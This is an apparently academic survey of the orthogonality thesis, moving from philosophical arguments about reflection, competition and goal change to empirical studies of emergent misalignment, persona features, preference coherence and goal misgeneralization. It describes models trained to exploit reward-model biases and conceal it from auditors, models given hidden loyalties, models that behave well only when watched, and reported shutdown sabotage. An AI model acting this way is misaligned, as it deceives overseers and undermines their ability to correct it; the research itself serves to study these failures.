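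### What standard an agent would use to judge its goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. How often it would do so is an open question, but he expects it to change the goal rarely, if ever, outside special situations involving other agents.

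His reason is that comparing goals requires a standard. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and its current goal will nearly always lead to more. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't find a more fundamental standard and see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an agent that did this would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute.

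Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. He thinks it would likewise make it harder for the Go player to conclude that killing everyone has negative utility. To that agent, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, so the claim is false if killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins.

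This works for "utility", which is always some agent's utility, but less well for a word like "wrong". The Go player could learn what people mean by "wrong" and agree that killing everyone is wrong in that sense. For Häggström's argument to hold, the agent must be able to agree and still not care.

### The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's example of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays shows two different ways to criticise a goal. Parfit specifies that the man has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will be just as bad, that he will be the one who feels it, and that "Tuesday" is only a conventional name. Once it is Tuesday, he cares about pain in the normal way.

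That last detail gets him into trouble by his own standards. Suppose it is Monday and he is due to have a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. He will pay £1 to have an agonising one on Tuesday instead. After midnight he cares about Tuesday's pain, so he pays another £1 to go back to the Wednesday operation. He has spent £2 and is back where he began. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a defence of the man by the philosopher Sharon Street, who points out that on this reading his earlier and later selves are effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday one suffer.

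A skilled planner would want to resolve this conflict. On Monday the man could pay for a booking that he can't cancel, so that on Tuesday he has to follow the plan he made while indifferent. Or he could train himself to care about Tuesdays. Skill at planning exposes the conflict but doesn't favour the outcome that most people would call sane.

If the man didn't mind Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday, he would no longer be working against himself, though a sensation he doesn't mind may not be agony. The only objection left would be that the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony. Parfit thinks this is enough to make a preference irrational.

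David Hume held that reason can show that a desire rests on a false belief or that a plan won't work, but that a desire that survives both tests can't be contrary to reason. He said it wouldn't be contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

A paperclip maximiser resembles the second man. It wants the same thing every day and makes no mistake about what paperclips are, so reflection would expose no internal conflict. Someone who thinks that reflection would change its goal has to side with Parfit against Hume, and must also show that intelligence brings Parfit's kind of rationality. Parfit's example can't support the second claim, because the man's problem doesn't come from ignorance or poor reasoning.

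### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

Häggström argues that even if Hume is wrong and some goals really are better than others, this would change the paperclip maximiser's behaviour only under certain conditions. There must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and anyone who knows them must be compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his case.

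Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* considers how many specialists accept two views used to argue that a superintelligence would be moral. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

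Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. A professor could write excellent books on ethics and give good moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making a genuine moral judgement when she calls something wrong, perhaps because she uses the word only as other people do. In the same way, internalism allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge that killing was wrong.

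A realist could reply that such a machine would fail to grasp a moral truth, so it would not be better than people at everything. That may be right, but Bostrom's definition of intelligence allows for such a failure. The machine could also still predict exactly what a good person would judge, much as a colour-blind physicist can predict which objects other people will call red.

Another objection is that people do change their final goals when they think about them. Dung suggests that the human counterparts of an AI's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. This seems a weak reply, since some people fast to death for a cause. He also suggests, more convincingly, that goals and intelligence may be connected in people but not in machines. A person has many desires of uncertain strength and can use some of them to criticise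 others, while an agent designed to want only paperclips has no other desire with which to criticise that one.

Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, machines that become very intelligent may tend to acquire moral abilities too. Dung answers that having moral abilities is not the same as having moral motives. He says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain skills. That would be a discovery about learning, which reflection alone can't establish.

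Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the question of how many final goals an agent could settle on after unlimited revision. The orthogonality thesis suggests nearly all of them and the Tall Order suggests one, but the number could lie anywhere in between. A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* imagines an American and a Chinese nationalist who both become much more intelligent but stay loyal to their own countries, because their nationalism came from history rather than argument. But someone who eats meat and believes that all creatures matter equally might have to give up either the meat or the belief. Reflection would then remove inconsistent combinations of values and leave several consistent ones that conflict with each other.

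### Nick Land's argument from competition

A goal that survives reflection might still put an agent at a disadvantage. The philosopher Nick Land thinks this is true of every goal except intelligence itself. He calls the drive to think and to improve oneself, including one's own values, the "Will-to-Think". *Book review Xenosystems*, a review of his collected writings, summarises his argument that the alternative to this drive is deliberate stupidity, and that a deliberately stupid agent would probably lose a fight.

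Land starts from the instrumental goals that Bostrom expects most agents to share, such as survival and greater intelligence. According to Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, defenders of the orthogonality thesis think it is a mistake for a means to replace the end it was supposed to serve, as when someone pursues wealth for its own sake. Land thinks ends normally arise this way, as with animals' desire for food. He expects intelligence to become an end too, since it helps in getting nearly everything else.

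*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, develops this into an argument about which agents would win a long competition. It argues that, among agents that compete and improve themselves in complicated environments, those that value intelligence and keep their options open will have an advantage over those with a fixed, narrow goal. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and denies that intelligence makes an agent kind.

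An agent with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, supposedly has extra work to do. It must keep "paperclip" meaningful each time it replaces its model of the world, keep wanting paperclips after learning that training gave it this desire by accident, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. A rival that simply wants to become more capable avoids this work.

Even a tiny handicap could be decisive if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, and the first agent's resources grow by 10% per period while the second's grow by 9.9%. The first agent has twice as much as the second after about 760 periods and a hundred times as much after about 5,100.

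But the essay doesn't estimate the size of the handicap or show that only narrow agents have one. A paperclip maximiser can put off making paperclips and invest everything in growth, as long as that leads to more paperclips in the end. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake may waste more resources, because it has a reason to prove theorems that are useless in a fight, whereas the paperclip maximiser would prove only the useful ones.

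Putting off making paperclips is risky, however. If the competition never ends, the agent may never reach a safe moment to start, like the agent that always gains by pressing its button one step later. The paperclip agent would then keep its goal but behave just like an agent that wanted only to grow, so the goal would have no effect on the world.

The argument also assumes that competition rewards intelligence. One commenter on the essay noted that ants are very successful without much intelligence, and suggested that huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might defeat a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. Both may be right, but under different conditions. Numbers may matter more than intelligence when copying takes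 few resources and surroundings stay much the same.

The essay's evidence comes from human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they now map radiation left over from the early universe. This suggests that old desires can extend to new objects as intelligence grows. It is much weaker evidence about an agent with a single precise goal, because people never had one.

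### How the selection argument could turn out to be wrong

The author of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* commits himself to five tests, which is unusual in this debate. Each of these results would count against his view:

- Increasingly capable models keep the exact targets of their training through major changes in how they represent the world.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with, and don't drift towards expanding their options in general.
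- Agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection tends not to weaken parochial goals in people or in AIs.
- One agent secures a narrow goal permanently before competition has time to act.

The contest between narrow agents and seekers of intelligence is the most direct test of Land's idea, and researchers could simulate small versions of it. The result would depend heavily on how they built the environment, since it is easy to design one in which thinking helps a lot or very little. The last test is of no use as an experiment because its result would come too late to act on.

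The last test is also the essay's most serious problem. If a paperclip maximiser gained control of the world early, no rival would remain to punish its choice of goal. The essay's answer is that staying in control would take enormous intelligence, because the winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That gives the winner a good reason to remain intelligent but no reason to stop wanting paperclips, since it would do all this work to protect them. Its descendants might drift towards other goals and restart the competition, but a winner that foresaw this could avoid making independent descendants.

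One commenter replied that the essay argues against a claim the orthogonality thesis doesn't make. According to the commenter, the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. The commenter says it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, a claim the commenter calls obviously false.

The comment is right about the existence version, as the essay concedes. The no-extra-cost version is less secure. If keeping a goal through changes of worldview unavoidably took extra resources, that would count against this version even if the agent had no rivals. Apart from this, the essay argues against the likelihood version.

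### Values that come from survival

Living things give the clearest examples of values that selection has shaped. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to organisms' need to keep rebuilding themselves or die. On this account, things are good or bad for an organism depending on whether they help or interfere with that rebuilding. Evolution has built substitutes for this test into animals. For example, an animal that tastes a bitter berry can spit it out before being poisoned, so selection can act without the animal dying.

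Intelligence that evolved in this way serves survival from the start. Heylighen's conclusion about machines, however, is nearly the opposite of Land's. He argues that large language models produce text for people and take their goals from users' requests, so they have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. If so, intelligence and a desire to survive are connected in animals because of how animals became intelligent, and a system with a different origin may lack that connection. Such a system might still protect itself as a means to some other goal. Heylighen doubts this too, because he thinks a machine whose intelligence and values were separate couldn't work in the real world.

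The obstacle Heylighen has in mind is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision without checking them all. Even thirty yes-or-no facts about an action's result allow more than a billion combinations. He concludes that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function. In his view, language models avoid the problem because they absorb human values and knowledge from text, and these values help them concentrate on what is relevant.

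His point is plausible for goals like human welfare, which depend on many facts in complicated ways. It is less convincing for paperclips, because a rule that counts paperclips ignores nearly all of those billion combinations. Predicting how many paperclips an action will produce is still hard, but an agent that wants to help people also has to make predictions, and both agents can use approximations. A paperclip-making agent can learn which facts are relevant by finding out which ones affect the number of paperclips.

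### Agents that gain by changing what they want

Even without destroying an agent, other agents can give it a reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that has to decide whether to keep a promise. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wants Alice's help and offers to pay her afterwards. With her help it can make 1,000 paperclips, but paying her uses up wire for 200 of them. Without her help it can make only 300.

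| What happens | Paperclips | Original utility | Utility with a penalty of 500 for breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice helps and the agent pays | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Alice helps and the agent doesn't pay | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Alice doesn't help | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Once Alice has helped, the original agent won't pay her, because it prefers 1,000 paperclips to 800. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the agent makes 300. If the agent first adds the penalty to its utility function, and Alice can see that it has, she knows it will pay, because it now values not paying at 500 and paying at 800. She helps, and the agent makes 800 paperclips instead of 300, so the change is worthwhile by its original standard.

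According to Miller and colleagues, an agent that changes its own goal will usually expect to do better by its old utility function, care how other agents treat it, and have goals that those agents can at least partly see. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no such reason to change, and they say that the orthogonality thesis applies fully to it.

The agent could often avoid the change. It might leave the money with someone Alice trusts, who would pay her when she finished. A reputation for honesty might also be enough, although Miller and colleagues think reputation matters less when an agent can always win back trust by rewriting itself.

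Complete honesty isn't always the best choice either. Suppose an attacker threatens an agent's castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak and is worth 100 to the agent. If the agent can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can tell from its silence that the castle is weak and will destroy it. The average loss is 50. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attacker stays unsure and only raids the fields, for a loss of perhaps 20.

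Threats can produce a much bigger change. In an example from Häggström, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to replace its goal with preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser adopts the new goal. Häggström notes that this may not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer account of rational choice designed partly to resist blackmail.

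A series of such changes can turn an agent against its original goal even if it approves of each one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by accepting only changes that its original goal would also approve, but its first ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

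Competition puts the most pressure on agents' goals when many equally advanced agents compete for resources and any that falls slightly behind will die. Suppose each agent gives a share p of its utility function to being the kind of partner that others want, and the rest to its original goal. An agent with a p of 0.61 attracts slightly better partners than one with a p of 0.60, and so gets more resources. If the least successful agents keep dying, p rises towards 1 among the survivors. The agents would all be better off by their original standards if they agreed to limit p to, say, 0.5. But each could gain by secretly exceeding the limit, perhaps by showing its real values only to a neighbour.

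This competition favours credible allies rather than the intelligence-loving agents Land expects, and it may not produce a single type of agent. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents dividing $100. An agent that would rather have nothing than less than $80 does well against a flexible partner, but two such agents paired together get nothing. A population could therefore settle into a mixture of stubborn and flexible agents. An agent that began by wanting paperclips would probably also keep a small desire for them, because it would have insisted early on that any later change to its goals must lead to more paperclips.

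## How training ties a system's goals to the tasks it learns

The arguments about reflection and competition start with an agent that already has a goal. A large language model instead gets any goals it has from training, the same process that gives it its skills. Its developers never write it a utility function.

One commenter on Armstrong's paper thought this defeated the orthogonality thesis for an important class of machines. The commenter was defending an argument associated with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a superintelligence wouldn't cover the universe in smiley faces, because that would be stupid. If a machine reaches human level by absorbing human culture, the commenter argued, it will also absorb human ideas about which goals are stupid. Another commenter added that people will develop a superintelligence over many years rather than pick one at random from all possible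 minds, so its goals will probably have something to do with profit or with what people care about.

A defender of the thesis replied that the second point was a genuine argument but didn't support Goertzel's. That seems right. The second point is about which machines people will build, so it counts against the likelihood version but not the existence version. Goertzel's argument requires the machine to share the human view of stupid goals, not just to know what that view is. Human culture is also full of villains, and a network that predicts text well must be able to continue a murderer's monologue as convincingly as a nurse's, so culture alone doesn't determine which of them it will behave like.

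### Why a trained network has no separate part for its goal

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the network goes through an enormous amount of text and gives a probability to each possible next word. In fine-tuning, the developers train it further on examples of the answers they want, or reward it for good ones. Pre-training and fine-tuning on examples both adjust the weights slightly in the directions that reduce the error, just as in training a network to recognise cats. For text, the error, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is 1.61 when p is 0.2 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

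Suppose the next words are a doctor's advice to a patient. The network can make them more probable by representing more medical knowledge or by adopting more of a careful doctor's manner. The training rule changes whichever weights reduce the loss, regardless of which of these the change affects, and a single weight may affect both.

The developers' goal stays outside the network, in their choice of examples and rewards. A designer could make the workshop agent want needles by replacing one rule, without changing its forecasts. To change what a trained network tends to do, developers normally have to train it again, as with any amortised policy, and this may also change what it can do. The interchangeable version is therefore false as a description of how people build these networks. Training could still produce something inside a network that works like a separate goal, and only experiments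 can show whether it does.

### Training a model to write insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour far beyond that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's group counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

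In a control experiment, the user asked for the same sort of insecure code for a course on computer security. Training on these examples mostly didn't produce the effect. The code was nearly identical, so the difference seemed to come from what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving the user in the original examples and helping in the control.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme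 and counterfeiting money.

The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be safety training wearing off. It appeared again when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written example, so they take this result as a sign that the training draws on something the model already represents.

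These experiments link goals to training, but not to types of task. Models trained on correct answers also learned to write code or give advice about cars, and they didn't become malicious. The change in the other models came from how the assistant in their training examples treated the user. So the results don't support the idea that a system good at one kind of problem must have a particular final goal.

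### Why the narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity suppressed the misalignment. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

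Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. To find where these features came from, they searched a million web documents of the kind used in pre-training, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The commenter on Armstrong's paper was therefore right that such a system takes its tendencies from human culture, but this is less reassuring than it sounded, because that culture includes these stories.

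Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave a model with 14 billion weights the same answers twice, describing the speaker as reckless the first time and as cautious the second, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. He did this for four unrelated subjects, and the differences largely overlapped. When he blocked this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training examples. In this one model, the narrow behaviour and the broader misalignment seem to depend on the same pattern of activity.

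If these results hold more widely, a trained network may have something like a single setting that changes its behaviour on many subjects at once. This is closer to a replaceable goal than we would expect from the training rule alone. But the setting seems to switch the model between characters it has already learned from text, and none of these experiments suggests that anyone could use it to make the model maximise paperclips.

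Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, answers to more distant questions were less evil, with an average correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning helps predict its scores afterwards.

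When Li and colleagues rewrote the training data in another format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A change of goal shouldn't depend so heavily on format, so this favours their view that the model is generalising from similar cases. But a model could learn to play a character mainly in situations like those in its training, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

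Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found models that behave in this way in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told the model to format its answers as code. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples were enough to undo the effect of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even 10,000 only hid the misalignment, which coding cues could still bring out.

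### How strong the evidence is

The security-course control now looks weaker than it did in 2025. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on those examples does give misaligned answers when the prompt mentions an educational purpose. In Nadaf's smaller model, the rates of misaligned answers were 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version, the reverse of the original result. The assistant's implied intention may matter in some models, but the evidence that it matters in general is weak.

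Misalignment is also hard to measure. Most studies ask another language model to score each answer and count the answer as misaligned if its score falls below a threshold. In *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless examples of unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of about 5% is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything malicious. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models had seemed to recover from misalignment almost at once largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

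Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on good answers to the same questions, and the controls' behaviour changed very little. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced essentially no misaligned answers to Betley's original eight questions, but it increased discrimination.

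The effect is therefore real, though its size depends on the training examples, the model and the choice of questions. Where it occurs, it makes some combinations of goals harder to produce. For example, a developer who wanted a model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise kind would have to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. This matters for the likelihood version, because it affects what people will build by accident or with little effort. It would count against the no-extra-cost version only if the difficulty came from the goal itself rather than from current training methods.

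### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether released language models have internally consistent preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

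They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and looked for the values that best fitted the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, this is Φ(1), or about 84%. If these numbers also predict choices that the researchers didn't use to find them, the model's preferences are coherent in the sense that one scale of utility accounts for them.

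The fit improved steadily as models became larger. Circular preferences also became rarer, making up fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Choosing at random would make a quarter of triples circular, since two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice among three outcomes are cycles. This improvement with size is what one would expect from Taylor's argument about inconsistent preferences.

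The preferences of more capable models also resembled each other more closely. In this sample, a model's ability therefore gave some indication of its preferences, contrary to the likelihood version. But Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the preferences converged because the models were pre-trained on much of the same text. If so, an equally capable model trained on different text might not share them.

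Some of the increase in coherence could be an increase in reading ability, because answering a questionnaire consistently is itself a skill. A weak model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between every pair once the researchers combine its answers from the two orders. A better model will appear to have acquired preferences when it starts to read the options properly. The method is also weak because the models could not decline a question and their choices had no consequences.

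Coherent answers also don't show whose preferences they express. An actor playing Scrooge well would choose money over company every time. Gupta and colleagues warn that a model's outputs often follow cues in the prompt and incentives from training instead of stable convictions. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. These checks make it less likely that the preferences are an accident of the A-or-B format, but a model that consistently played one character would pass them too.

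### Giving a model an unusual objective

If developers can train a capable model to have almost any aim they choose, goals and skills are easier to separate than emergent misalignment suggests. In a mild case of this, Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a much stranger objective, which was to please reward models. A reward model is a network that developers use in training to score answers in place of a person. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, a group that included Marks, later repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

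1. They trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that took advantage of these biases, but left out five of them.
3. They trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five biases that the researchers had left out. It knew about them only from the documents, so it must have combined that information with a tendency learned from other cases. This resembles the division between a world model and a goal, although no one had built the network with separate parts. When the researchers used a simpler method, training the model only to copy high-scoring answers, the tendency didn't extend to the five biases in the same way. The training method can therefore determine whether a model acquires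 something like a general aim or only a set of habits.

After the third stage, the model almost never admitted what it was doing, even when an automated questioner knew the secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The variety of these tendencies supports the existence version for systems of roughly this ability. It doesn't show that every goal would be equally easy to instil, since all 14 are things a person might do and examples of them were presumably in the pre-training data.

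### How much ability survives a change of aims

Changing a model's aims would be weak evidence for the thesis if it also made the model stupid. Domingues and colleagues checked for this with three tests, covering school science, arithmetic problems and following instructions. They measured the increase in each bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to increase:

increase = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

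If a model deceives people in 10% of answers before fine-tuning and 37% afterwards, the increase is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. The table gives averages over all 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

| Model | Increase in bad behaviour | Change in test scores | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
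| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B behaved much worse after fine-tuning but did about as well on the tests as before. Ministral-3-14B changed the most and lost the most ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method reached too little of that network to have much effect. A model's size was not clearly related to how far its behaviour shifted.

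The last column is weaker evidence for a clean separation, because six of the eight models, including some whose test scores rose, gave noticeably fewer coherent answers. The tests also consist of short questions, while intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes planning, which may take many steps. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes shows a cleaner separation. It gave misaligned answers only when a question mentioned fishing or the sea, and it was as accurate as the original on a standard test of truthfulness.

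### What behaviour can show about a final goal

Researchers had already separated skill from aim in much simpler systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end, so the coin was evidently not its goal.

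Training the agent for longer on the same levels couldn't have revealed this. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the agent is after the coin or the right-hand end. For any behaviour the observer sees,

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | coin) / P(behaviour | right-hand end).

In the training levels both goals lead to the same behaviour, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 1 after a thousand games. Suppose that in a level with the coin in the middle, an agent that wanted the coin would miss it once in 20 tries, and an agent that wanted the right-hand end would miss it 18 times in 20. If the agent misses the coin once, the odds become 18 to 1 that it wants the right-hand end.

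Langosco and colleagues point out that the agent might instead have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests favoured the simpler explanation that it had learned to move right. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not distinguished between wanting yellow things and wanting lines.

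Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin by training further on the new levels, without any information about reward there. The same skills served either goal, and none of these results suggests that the skills needed for CoinRun favour one over the other.

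Telling a final goal from an instrumental one is harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It behaved as if collecting keys had become a goal in itself. The researchers could detect this because they had created a situation where pursuing the instrumental goal no longer served the final one.

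Language models are harder to test in this way because the same answer can have many causes. Gupta and colleagues list four possible ones: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, using a rule of thumb such as "finish the task", and having a genuine internal goal. They give the example of experiments in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation found that much of this behaviour came from unclear instructions and the incentive to complete a task.

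A model might also behave well because it expected its developers to retrain it if it didn't. In every situation where it expected them to notice bad behavior, it would act exactly like a model that wanted to behave well. Observers could tell the two apart only by finding a situation where those expectations changed, or by finding the goal in the network's internal activity.

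## What the limits imply for superintelligence

Because behaviour reveals little about a system's final goal, people often argue about superintelligence from general principles such as the orthogonality thesis. But different claims about superintelligence depend on different versions of the thesis.

| Claim | Version it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could be hostile | Existence | Nothing |
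| Developers could build a general intelligence first and choose its goal later | Interchangeable | A way to find and replace the part that holds the goal |
| A hostile superintelligence would be as capable as a friendly one with equal resources | No-extra-cost | The two goals take about the same amount of computation |
| A system's intelligence is little evidence of whether it is hostile | Likelihood | Nothing |
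| A superintelligence will probably be hostile | None is enough | Evidence about which goals developers actually produce |

The likelihood version of the orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence is about as likely to be hostile as any other system. If developers' methods gave one system in 100 a hostile goal, about one superintelligence in 100 would be hostile. The thesis doesn't determine that rate, which could also be 99 in 100.

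### How possibility becomes probability

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper accuses some people who worry about AI of a "motte and bailey" argument, which means making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and later returning to the bold one. The modest claim here is that a hostile superintelligence is possible. A bolder claim, which Cooper considers plausible, is that there is a substantial chance of one. A much bolder claim is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a friendly superintelligence is extremely unlikely.

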